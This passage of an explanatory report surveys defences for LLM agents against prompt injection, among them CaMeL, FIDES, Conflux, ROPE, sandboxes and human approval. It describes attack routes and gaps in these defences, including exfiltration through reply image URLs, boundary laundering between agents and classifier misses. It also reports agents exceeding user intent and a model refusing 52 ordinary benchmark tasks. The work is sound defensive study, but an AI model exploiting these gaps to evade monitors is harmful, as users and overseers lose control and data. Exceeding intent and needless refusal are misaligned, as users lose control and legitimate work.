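The invoice policy allows any of 90 due dates, only one of which is correct. If planted text makes the assistant choose a wrong one, the monitor approves the call and the company pays late. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the access a task needs. The hotel attacks they left out of their tests are of this kind, because the agent was supposed to book a hotel and only its choice of hotel was wrong.

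Progent also doesn't cover what the agent writes in its answer, because it checks only tool calls. In EchoLeak, the stolen data left through an image URL in Copilot's reply. A monitor on tool calls would have recorded only that Copilot searched the company's documents, as it did for any question.

Tool-call policies also leave a gap for agents that click on a screen. A rule can require that a payment go to a certain account, but a click may contain only a position on the page or the number of a button. The attack in which a false "Read More" button led to a purchase used a click that most policies would have to allow. Shi and colleagues don't apply Progent to such agents, though they suggest future policies could limit clicks to certain parts of the screen.

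More precise rules can reduce the harm in some cases. If the assistant's task were to pay the invoice, the company could allow payments only to the account it has on file for that supplier, and only up to the amount on the purchase order. This works because the company has its own records of the account and the amount. Its only source for the due date is the supplier's e-mail, so a rule on the date's value can't distinguish a true date from a false one. A rule that also depends on where the date came from could still limit what the assistant does with it.

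## Keeping untrusted data away from decisions: separate planners and data tracking

Checking each tool call limits the damage once the supplier's e-mail has misled the office assistant. Some defences go further by keeping the e-mail away from the model that chooses the tool calls, or by recording everything the e-mail has influenced and restricting the assistant accordingly. These designs can guarantee that certain attacks fail, which training and detectors can't, but most also prevent the agent from doing some of its ordinary tasks.

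### One model plans and another reads

In April 2023, Willison proposed building an assistant from two language models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software makes the tool calls and passes data between the two models. In the invoice job, this would work roughly as follows:

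1. The privileged model asks for the invoice e-mail. The software fetches it, stores it under the name EMAIL and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the due date in EMAIL. The software stores the answer as DATE, again without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model requests a calendar event on DATE. The software fills in the actual date just before it calls the calendar.

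If the e-mail contains a request for a contract, only the quarantined model reads that request, and it cannot send anything. The supplier could still trick the quarantined model into returning a false date. The software must also keep the contents of DATE from the privileged model, because they might include a planted instruction.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, list this among six patterns for building agents. They doubt that general-purpose agents based on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits what an agent can do. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

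| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, but the agent can't use what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the details of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
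| Two models | The planner handles untrusted data only by name | Falsify the data behind a name |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt from the input once the agent has acted on it | Mislead the agent through documents, since the pattern targets text in the prompt |

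For example, an agent might search a folder for this month's invoices and e-mail them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, one model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could write a malicious file that gets included, but could have achieved the same by sending a real invoice.

### CaMeL runs the plan as a program

CaMeL follows the code-then-execute pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues, who also built the AgentDojo benchmark, introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works and test it with several agents. (One of them also worked on CaMeL itself.) The algorithm has five steps:

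1. The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program.
2. A special interpreter, which is software that executes the program, runs it and keeps all tool results to itself.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for it.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it, and passes these tags on to anything computed from that value.
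5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the call's parameters against a security policy, and blocks the call if it breaks the policy.

For the invoice job, a simplified program might have three lines:

```
email = search_mail("supplier invoice")
due_date = ask_reader("When is this invoice due?", email, answer="date")
add_event(title="Invoice due", day=due_date, guests=[])
```

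The interpreter runs the first line, which searches the mailbox, and tags the e-mail as coming from the supplier and readable only by the employee and the supplier. The privileged model has already written the program, so nothing in the e-mail can add a line to it.

In the second line, the quarantined model reads the whole e-mail, including any planted sentence, but it can only return a date. The interpreter gives that date the same tags as the e-mail.

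The third line adds the event if the calendar policy allows it. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a CaMeL policy allows a calendar event if every guest is trusted. This event has no guests, so the policy allows it.

A planted request to forward a contract would fail because no line of the program sends mail. If the user had also asked the assistant to send the supplier a confirmation, the program would include a line to send it. A policy could then check that the supplier is allowed to read all the data used to write the message, which would block a confirmation containing the company's price notes.

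The main guarantee, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, is that an agent's tool calls stay within a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. They count tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description could influence the program before it runs. FIDES and ROPE, two other defences that track data, also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy.

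Untrusted data can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs. Suppose the user asks the assistant to alert the finance director if the invoice is overdue. A supplier who writes a false date can trigger or prevent the alert. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach because the user's request allowed for both outcomes.

They also discuss two flaws that Garby, Gordon and Sands found in CaMeL:

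- **Missed dependencies.** Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" if the e-mail mentions a deadline. If there is no deadline, the second assignment never runs, and the interpreter may leave "urgent" tagged as trusted. But its value depends on the e-mail in either case.
- **Leaks through retries.** CaMeL can try again after a failed run. Whether a policy makes a run fail can depend on private data, so a series of failures can reveal some of it.

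On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped far more attacks than marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request did. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe its effect on ordinary tasks there as comparatively modest, but they and others have since measured much larger drops in performance on harder tasks.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the most common labels. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label marks it as public (L) or secret (H). When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. With the symbol ⊔ for combining labels:

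*T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H*

Microsoft's system FIDES attaches both kinds of label to everything an agent processes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also describe a more detailed confidentiality label, which lists everyone who may read the data. If one piece of data has integrity *i<sub>1</sub>* and readers *R<sub>1</sub>*, and another has *i<sub>2</sub>* and *R<sub>2</sub>*, the combination has the label:

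*(i<sub>1</sub> ⊔ i<sub>2</sub>, R<sub>1</sub> ∩ R<sub>2</sub>)*

Only people on both lists may read the result. The table shows how this could work in the invoice job.

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The supplier's e-mail | Untrusted | Employee, supplier |
| A contract in the company's files | Trusted | Employee, finance director |
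| All three together | Untrusted | Employee |

Suppose the e-mail leads the model to propose sending the contract to a stranger. The model's input now contains all three items, so anything it writes has the label in the last row. A policy that allows outgoing mail only from a trusted context would block the call. A policy that checks the recipient against the list of readers would also block it, because the stranger isn't on the list. Neither policy depends on recognising the planted instruction.

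The same labels would stop the assistant from sending the supplier the company's negotiation notes through a series of individually permitted calls. But they would also block a summary of those notes that the user wanted to send, unless someone with the right authority removed the restriction. In the table, the assistant also couldn't send the finance director a comparison of the invoice and the contract, because the director isn't a permitted reader of the supplier's e-mail. The company has to set its lists of permitted readers sensibly.

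If the planner read every e-mail directly, its context would soon become untrusted, and the policy would block most useful actions. FIDES avoids this by storing a tool result under a name, as in Willison's pattern, but only if the result would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can read all other results and use them to choose its next step, while CaMeL's planner must write its program before any tool runs.

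FIDES can also use a quarantined model to extract a fact in a fixed format from a hidden result. It adds the format to the label, so a policy can treat a date or a yes-or-no answer differently from free text. A company might reasonably let a date from an untrusted invoice reach the planner, because a date can't contain an order to forward a contract, though it could still be false.

This doesn't help with every task. If a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, the planner can't choose the right tools until it reads them. If an outsider could have written some of the tasks, the planner must either leave them hidden and fail, or read them and lose permission for consequential actions.

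With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Some attacks succeeded when its policy checks were off, so hiding data wasn't enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. It did 6.3% worse than the basic planner without the checks because of its extra complexity. These are Microsoft's own results, on models from 2024.

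### Conflux and the permissions of everyone involved

An agent whose context becomes untrusted when it reads an e-mail follows a rule much like the low-water-mark rule in K. J. Biba's 1977 report for the research organisation MITRE. Under Biba's rule, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level of integrity, so reading can reduce what the program may do but never increase it. According to Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, a later system called LOMAC brought this rule to ordinary computers and ran into the same conflict between security and usefulness.

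Their own design, Conflux, replaces the single integrity level with the permissions of particular people. For each action *a* in a run *e*, it builds a decision context, *DC(e, a)*, which contains every principal whose information has reached the model or the action's important parameters. It allows the action only if all of them have permission for it:

*P(u, a) is true for every u in DC(e, a)*

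The agent's authority is therefore the intersection of these principals' permissions. If *X* and *Y* are sets of principals, and *Permitted(X)* is the set of actions that everyone in *X* may take, then:

*if X ⊆ Y, then Permitted(Y) ⊆ Permitted(X)*

Suppose an employee may send mail, edit files and add calendar events, a colleague may only edit files and add events, and the supplier may do none of these. An agent that has read only the employee's request can do all three. After it reads the colleague's report, it can no longer send mail, and after it reads the supplier's e-mail, it can do none of the three. Conflux takes these permissions from the company's existing access-control system, so the company doesn't need to write new policies.

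This is also why Conflux refuses to add an honest supplier's due date to the calendar. It can avoid some refusals by reordering the work. If the user asks the assistant to book a meeting and summarise the supplier's e-mail, the assistant can book the meeting before opening the e-mail. Reordering doesn't help with the invoice job, because the calendar entry depends on what the supplier wrote.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that this rule prevents privilege escalation if five assumptions hold:

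- every consequential action goes through the check
- the provenance record includes everyone who influenced the model's proposal or the action
- the software applies the rule correctly
- it checks permissions again immediately before acting
- the decision context contains at least one principal and nobody unknown

They consider accurate provenance the most contestable of these. The record has to include anyone who affected the choice of tool or recipient, or who controls which messages reach the model. If any input has no recorded author, Conflux treats the whole context as unknown and blocks the action. An agent that reads ordinary web pages would probably have its actions blocked often.

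There is little evidence yet on how Conflux would perform in practice. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt mostly tested small formal models of the design, one of which had a single principal, action and permission. They also ran it on AgentDojo, but only with small language models and read-only tasks. These runs couldn't show whether Conflux blocks harmful actions, or how many useful ones it would refuse.

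### When a fixed plan stops working

Xiang and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, argue that general-purpose agents need to change their plans as they work. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to plot last week's sales from a billing service, but the agent's program calls an address that the service has retired. A useful agent would look up the new address in the documentation, but an agent with a fixed program can only repeat the failed call.

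The program could include a branch for this error, but nobody can list every possible error in advance, and an attacker may be able to influence which branch the program takes.

Fixed policies can be both too strict and too lenient. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, CaMeL's payment policy on AgentDojo requires that the recipient come only from the user and be allowed to see all the payment details. If an employee asks an agent to pay a supplier's bill and the account number appears only in the bill, the policy blocks a legitimate payment. If a user asks the agent to repay Joe for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, planted text could inflate the price. The policy would still allow the payment because it only restricts who receives the money.

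Besides having a model judge short, structured descriptions of changes to a plan or policy, they make two further proposals:

- **Listing instructions.** The model lists the instructions it intends to follow, and software traces each one to its source. The software can then block instructions from outside or ask the user about them.
- **Writing a check in advance.** A model writes a small program that accepts only the expected data. For the invoice, the program might accept only a date from the line labelled "due date".

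With these proposals, Xiang and colleagues aim to make attacks difficult while keeping the agent useful. They think this is more realistic than a complete guarantee, and they point out that human assistants also make mistakes. They report no experiments on either proposal. An attacker might also plant an instruction that tells the model to leave that instruction off the list, a problem they acknowledge but do not fully resolve.

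### ROPE checks where each value came from

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, let the agent change its plan freely and check the origin of the values that could do the most harm. Their system works in four steps:

1. During set-up, a model lists the sensitive parameters of each tool, such as the recipient of a payment, and gives each one a default rule about where its value may come from. A person reviews the list.
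2. At the start of each task, a model called the router adjusts these rules. It reads only trusted information, including the user's request. If the user says to follow Alice's e-mail, the router can accept values from messages whose authenticated sender is Alice.
3. As the agent works, ordinary software records where each piece of text came from. It relies on the platform's records and ignores any claims in the text itself.
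4. Before any call that changes or sends something, fixed code checks that each sensitive value appears in full in a source that its rule accepts.

The accepted sources can include the user's request, authenticated messages from people the user named, and the user's protected records, such as past transactions. Calls that only read data always go through.

In the invoice job, the router could accept the supplier as a source because the user asked for that supplier's invoice. ROPE would then allow a due date from the supplier's authenticated e-mail, which Conflux would refuse, but reject a date that appeared only in a stranger's message. But the check compares text literally, so if the e-mail gives the date as "3 November" and the agent writes it in numbers, a rule that requires the date to appear in the e-mail would block the call.

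Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in software development, shopping and daily life that often require an agent to change its plan. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, including those for simpler versions of ROPE that use the same rules for every task.

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
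| Accept only values from the user's request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Use the default rules for every task | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE, with rules adjusted for each task | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Accept any value the agent has found | 35.0% | 30.6% |

The agent completed 28 of the 60 tasks with no defence and 22 with ROPE. It completed 11 with DRIFT, which holds an agent closely to a plan based on the user's request, and 9 with PFI, which replaces untrusted content with placeholders. With Progent it completed only 4, although Progent's developers had found almost no loss in task completion on AgentDojo.

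CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four agent models. This fits the argument that fixed plans fail when conditions change, but the set-up may explain some of the failures. CaMeL's planner needs the format of each tool's output in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the benchmarks they used.

ROPE's usefulness depends on a capable router. The main results used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router. With three cheaper models in that role, attack success rose to between 1.6% and 5.8%, because those models relaxed the rules more often. Forbidding the router to relax any default rule reduced attack success to zero, but the agent then completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of tasks with the cheaper routers.

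Across AgentDyn and AgentDojo, 51 standard attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which ROPE doesn't check. Another 21 placed harmful content in a message to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let the agent take a sensitive value from content that an attacker could write.

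ROPE can also block ordinary payments. In one AgentDyn task, a user asks the agent to download an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The payee's account appears only in the bill, which ROPE treats as untrusted, so it blocks the payment. CaMeL's payment policy would block it too. A company could avoid this problem for a supplier whose account number is already in its protected payment records, but not for a new supplier.

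### CaMeL with several agents

Suppose the office assistant passes the invoice to a finance agent, and both agents run CaMeL. The assistant's planner never sees the invoice, but its program may copy text from the invoice into the message it sends to the finance agent. The finance agent treats that message as its user's request, so its planner reads the supplier's text as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

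They demonstrated it with three CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2. A user asked the agents to summarize job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack, and the applicant database contained a planted instruction. The first agent read the database and the second wrote the summary, both using the same programs they would have used without the attack. The second agent included the summary in its message to a third, which handled notifications. The third agent wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also e-mailed it to an outside address.

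Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this weakness is general. If a parent agent calls at least one other agent as a tool, and at least one tool in the system returns untrusted data, then some user request will let that data influence an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can use one tool's result in a call to another tool, which most useful systems need to do.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. The instruction goes to the receiving agent's planner, and the data travels separately as named values that the planner can't read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The data keeps its tags when it reaches the next agent. In the invoice job, the assistant would tell the finance agent to pay the attached invoice, and would send the invoice's text separately as data.

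To test this, they divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and had another agent coordinate those agents. The new benchmark has the same 97 user tasks and 949 attack cases for each model. The table compares systems with no CaMeL, with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and with multi-CaMeL.

| Model | Tasks completed: none / separate / multi | Attack success: none / separate / multi |
|---|---|---|
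| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% | 2.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them all. However, it sharply reduced task completion for the models that most needed protection. GPT-4.1, for example, completed less than a third as many tasks with multi-CaMeL as without it. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by about 21 percentage points, although none of these fixed, non-adaptive attacks had worked on it even without multi-CaMeL.

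Claude Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks even with no attack present. It may have refused them because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection. On the other 45 tasks, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

The losses were smaller on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which agents answer questions about industrial equipment. Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 13.4 percentage points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by less than one additional point. Across all five models, task completion fell by an average of 21.6 points with separate CaMeLs and a further 3.2 points with multi-CaMeL.

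Most of the failed tasks support NVIDIA's argument about fixed plans. Sometimes the need for an extra step became clear only after an agent had read some data, when its program could no longer change. In other runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, and the agent that had asked for it continued without detecting the substitution.

These tests covered only whether planted text could change the agents' plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off CaMeL's policies on where data may go. Leaving them on might have blocked a larger number of ordinary tasks. Multi-CaMeL works only when each agent takes instructions from a single parent, so it doesn't cover agents that exchange messages freely or share a memory. Because it uses CaMeL's interpreter, it can miss the same hidden dependencies, so the current software may still let untrusted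 data affect the instructions that one agent sends to another.

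## Sandboxes, network limits and human approval

A policy on tool calls works well when the call itself describes what will happen, as with an e-mail to a particular address, but less well when the call starts a program. For example, the office assistant might get a tool for running commands so that it can extract text from some suppliers' scanned invoices. A policy can check the program's name, but the program may do more than its name suggests, especially if planted text has led the assistant to change it.

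In a sandbox, the operating system restricts what the program can do while it runs, whatever the model outputs. But a sandbox can't block a permitted action that the user didn't want. Many products therefore require the user to approve the agent's riskier actions, but recent measurements suggest that people are bad at judging which ones to approve.

### What the operating system restricts

A program normally has the same rights as the person who started it. A sandbox takes most of these rights away:

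- **Files.** The program can read and write only in certain folders. The invoice reader might need one attachment and one folder for its output.
- **Network.** The program can connect only to certain servers, or to none.
- **Processes.** Any other program it starts has the same restrictions, and it can't freely ask programs outside the sandbox to act for it. Otherwise an unrestricted program could become another confused deputy.

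File limits and network limits are much weaker alone than together. The table shows what a hijacked invoice reader could still do.

| Limits in place | Remaining harm |
|---|---|
| Files only | Send everything in its permitted folders to a stranger |
| Network only | Alter a file that the computer later runs outside the sandbox, and so get network access after all |
| Both | Damage files in its permitted folders, or send their contents to a permitted server |

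As the last row shows, some risk remains even with both. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can still leak data the agent can read. The invoice reader doesn't need a network connection, so the company can avoid this risk by not giving it one. But an agent that has to download software or use an online service can't work without a connection.

### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

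A program that uses an online service usually needs a credential. If the credential is inside the sandbox, a hijacked program can copy it, and the thief can use it from another computer. Anthropic offers a way round this for Claude Code, its coding agent, using a proxy, which is a program that passes on network requests. If the company applied the same design to a program that fetches invoices from an online service, it would work as follows:

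1. The company lists the credential and the servers that may receive it.
2. The sandbox gives the program a placeholder, which changes with each session.
3. The program puts the placeholder in its request, as if it were the real credential.
4. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks that the server is on the list and replaces the placeholder with the real credential.
5. The service receives a valid request, although the program never had the secret.

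A stolen placeholder credential is useless away from the proxy. But the proxy adds the real credential to any request for a listed server, even if the request is harmful, so this design prevents theft of the real credential but not its misuse during the session. The credential still needs narrow scopes.

The set-up is also easy to get wrong. The proxy has to decrypt the program's traffic to replace the placeholder, which requires a setting that Anthropic calls experimental. If the company leaves out the list of servers for a credential, the proxy will send that credential to every site the sandbox permits. Claude Code protects only the credentials someone listed.

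### A coding agent's sandbox

Anthropic announced Claude Code's sandbox in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), partly as a way to interrupt users less often. If the operating system already confines a command, the user doesn't need to approve it. Anthropic's documentation, as of October 2026, gives these defaults:

| Question | Default | Stricter option |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No | An administrator can require it |
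| What if it can't start? | Commands run without it | Claude Code refuses to start |
| What can commands read? | Nearly the whole computer, including files with credentials | Block particular files or all personal folders |
| Where can they write? | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added | Block particular folders |
| Which sites can they contact? | None in advance, but the user can approve new ones | A fixed list with no exceptions |
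| What if the sandbox makes a command fail? | Claude may try it again outside, usually after an approval | Forbid such retries |

Some files stay protected even inside the project folder. A sandboxed command can't change Claude Code's own settings, because it could otherwise grant itself more access. This is Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor.

The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for files and web pages follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers on the user's computer run with the user's full access. A malicious tool package like postmark-mcp would therefore run outside the sandbox. A company can close this gap by running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

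By default, the proxy that enforces the network limit checks only the name of the site a program asks for, and it can't see the contents of an encrypted connection. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to disguise its real destination, and that allowing a site as broad as GitHub can let data leak, since anyone can have an account there.

In "auto mode", a separate model called a classifier reviews Claude's actions. Claude can list the extra sites that a command needs, and the classifier decides whether to allow them. The operating system still enforces the resulting list, but the list depends on a model's judgement, so a company that wants a limit no text can influence has to set a fixed list.

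In 2026, agents from several developers reached real outside systems during misconfigured tests. Limits outside the model work only if someone has set them up correctly, so there is reason to worry about a sandbox that is off by default and lets commands run without it when it fails to start.

### Limits on browsing agents

A browsing agent has to visit sites that nobody listed in advance, so restricting it to a short list of permitted servers would make it much less useful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, describes two other limits that some companies use.

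In "logged out" mode, the agent browses without the user's credentials, so it can't read the user's mail or order from their accounts. This removes access to private data, one part of Willison's lethal trifecta. The mode works for looking up a supplier's opening hours, but not for retrieving an invoice from a customer portal that requires a login.

The other is a check on links, which stops the agent from automatically opening a web address that isn't already in a public index. An address that contains a stolen password is normally new, so it won't be in the index, and the agent can't send the password by opening it. But the check doesn't affect what the agent does on an ordinary page, such as clicking a fake "Read More" button that places an order.

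Developers can also restrict the kinds of request an agent makes. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows settings for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that limit which sites it may contact and which types of web request it may make. OpenAI labels such network features in Codex, ChatGPT and its Atlas browser "Elevated Risk" to inform users, but the label doesn't restrict the agent.

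Agents that control a whole screen are harder to confine. Anthropic notes that when Claude opens applications on a user's computer, it works on the real desktop instead of in an isolated environment. The user approves each application, but once a mail program is approved, Claude can presumably email anyone.

### A restricted mode for sensitive users

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. It switches off or limits features that could carry data to an attacker, and doesn't try to recognise injections. OpenAI originally meant it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most users don't need it.

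According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages when the mode is on, so browsing sends no live request to an outside site. It may not display images in ordinary answers, which would close the kind of route that EchoLeak used. Deep Research, which ShadowLeak attacked, and agent mode are both off. Users can't give generated code network access, and ChatGPT can't download files.

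This is an expensive trade for anyone who uses ChatGPT as an agent, and it still leaves gaps:

- It is optional, and users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat.
- It doesn't affect Codex's network access.
- In a workspace that a company manages, connected apps may stay on. The administrator has to decide which ones to allow.
- Planted text can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file, and can still make an answer wrong.

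On the third point, OpenAI advises administrators that actions that change something in a trusted app are acceptable, with caution, if only trusted people can see the result. It advises against such actions if the administrator can't be sure of that. In the invoice job, adding an event to the employee's private calendar would probably pass this test, but adding one that could send invitations to outsiders would not.

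### What a sandbox can't decide

Suppose the company runs the entire assistant in a sandbox and lets it connect to two outside servers, one for mail and one for the bank. When the employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice and tell the supplier, it has to contact both.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to send a supplier a confirmation and a payment. If planted text makes the agent also send a contract to a stranger and a payment to an attacker's account, those actions go through the same mail server and bank as the ones the employee wanted. The sandbox permits all four actions because each uses a permitted program and a permitted server. To block only the harmful ones, even a proxy that could read the traffic would need information about what the employee had asked for and which account belongs to the supplier.

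The policies and data labels from the previous two sections can settle some of these cases, such as a payment to a supplier whose account is already on file. In the others, the company can refuse the action or ask a person to decide.

### How well do people review requests?

Human approval, like any other control, sometimes fails. The best data come from Claude Code, whose users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of the requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. To measure how well users review requests, someone has to add some that they should refuse.

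Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research company to work in a test environment. They knew that the study was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through the session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier that it uses in auto mode. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The published figures imply this breakdown:

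| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5% (right-hand column). This is the most discouraging result for anyone who hopes that a person will catch what the software misses.

The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people who keep seeing harmless requests stop reading them.

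The 13.6% figure may not apply generally. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, and a real attacker would try to make a request look routine. An employee might check a payment more carefully than a line of code, but the experiment didn't test that.

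Evidence from real use is consistent with this. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the sessions and because people who choose manual approval may be doing different work.

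A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80, the software had approved the action automatically, for example because the user had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

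Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may often reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the difference isn't a measure of security. Still, it suggests that people may review one meaningful decision better than many small ones.

### Replacing the reviewer with a classifier

Anthropic introduced auto mode to address approval fatigue, and began making it the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026. In auto mode, a classifier approves or rejects the agent's tool calls based on those calls and the user's messages. Anthropic explains that the software hides tool results from the classifier, so text planted in an invoice, for example, can't reach it directly. The software also hides the agent's own explanations, so that a misled agent's reasoning can't lead the classifier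 to approve a bad call.

If the user had asked the assistant only to add a due date to a calendar, the classifier would probably block a call that sends a contract to a stranger, because the call doesn't match the request. A wrong account number would be harder to catch, because the classifier's input doesn't show which document the number came from.

This is a model-level defence, and it makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic admits that someone who carefully reviews every action might be worse off with auto mode.

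Results are better in tests with planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the result is little evidence of how much the classifier adds. The effect was easier to see with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where OpenAI's similar review mode cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

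### What the prompt shows

Even an alert reviewer can judge only what the approval prompt shows. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a short command that runs an installation script looks routine, but approving it also approves all the code in the script.

An approval request can also be clear but false. If a forged message leads the agent to report that the finance director has approved a new bank account, even a careful employee may approve the payment unless they check who really wrote the message.

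A series of harmless approvals can add up to something the user would have refused. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions one by one can't reveal this, and proposes four principles for a better prompt. If the assistant wanted to send the supplier a message containing the company's negotiation notes, they might work like this:

- **Restate the intent.** The prompt repeats that the employee asked only for a due date.
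- **Bind the review to the exact action.** The approval covers this text and this recipient, and lapses if either changes.
- **Compose the consequence.** The prompt combines the steps, and warns that the supplier will learn the company's negotiating position.
- **Keep claims checkable.** The employee can open the e-mail that led to the message and see who sent it.

Ordinary software can handle the second and fourth from its own records. The first is harder, since the software can quote the request but may not be able to determine what it implies. The third probably needs a model to describe the combined effect, and planted text might influence that description.

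*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners care whether an agent's action matches their request, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. How closely they watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, as well as on trust, time and fatigue. An attack is therefore more likely to succeed during a routine task when the user is tired.

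### What official and industry guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote. NSA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 30 April. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

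One of their hypothetical cases resembles the invoice job. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and correspondence with suppliers, gives it wide access to finance, e-mail and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

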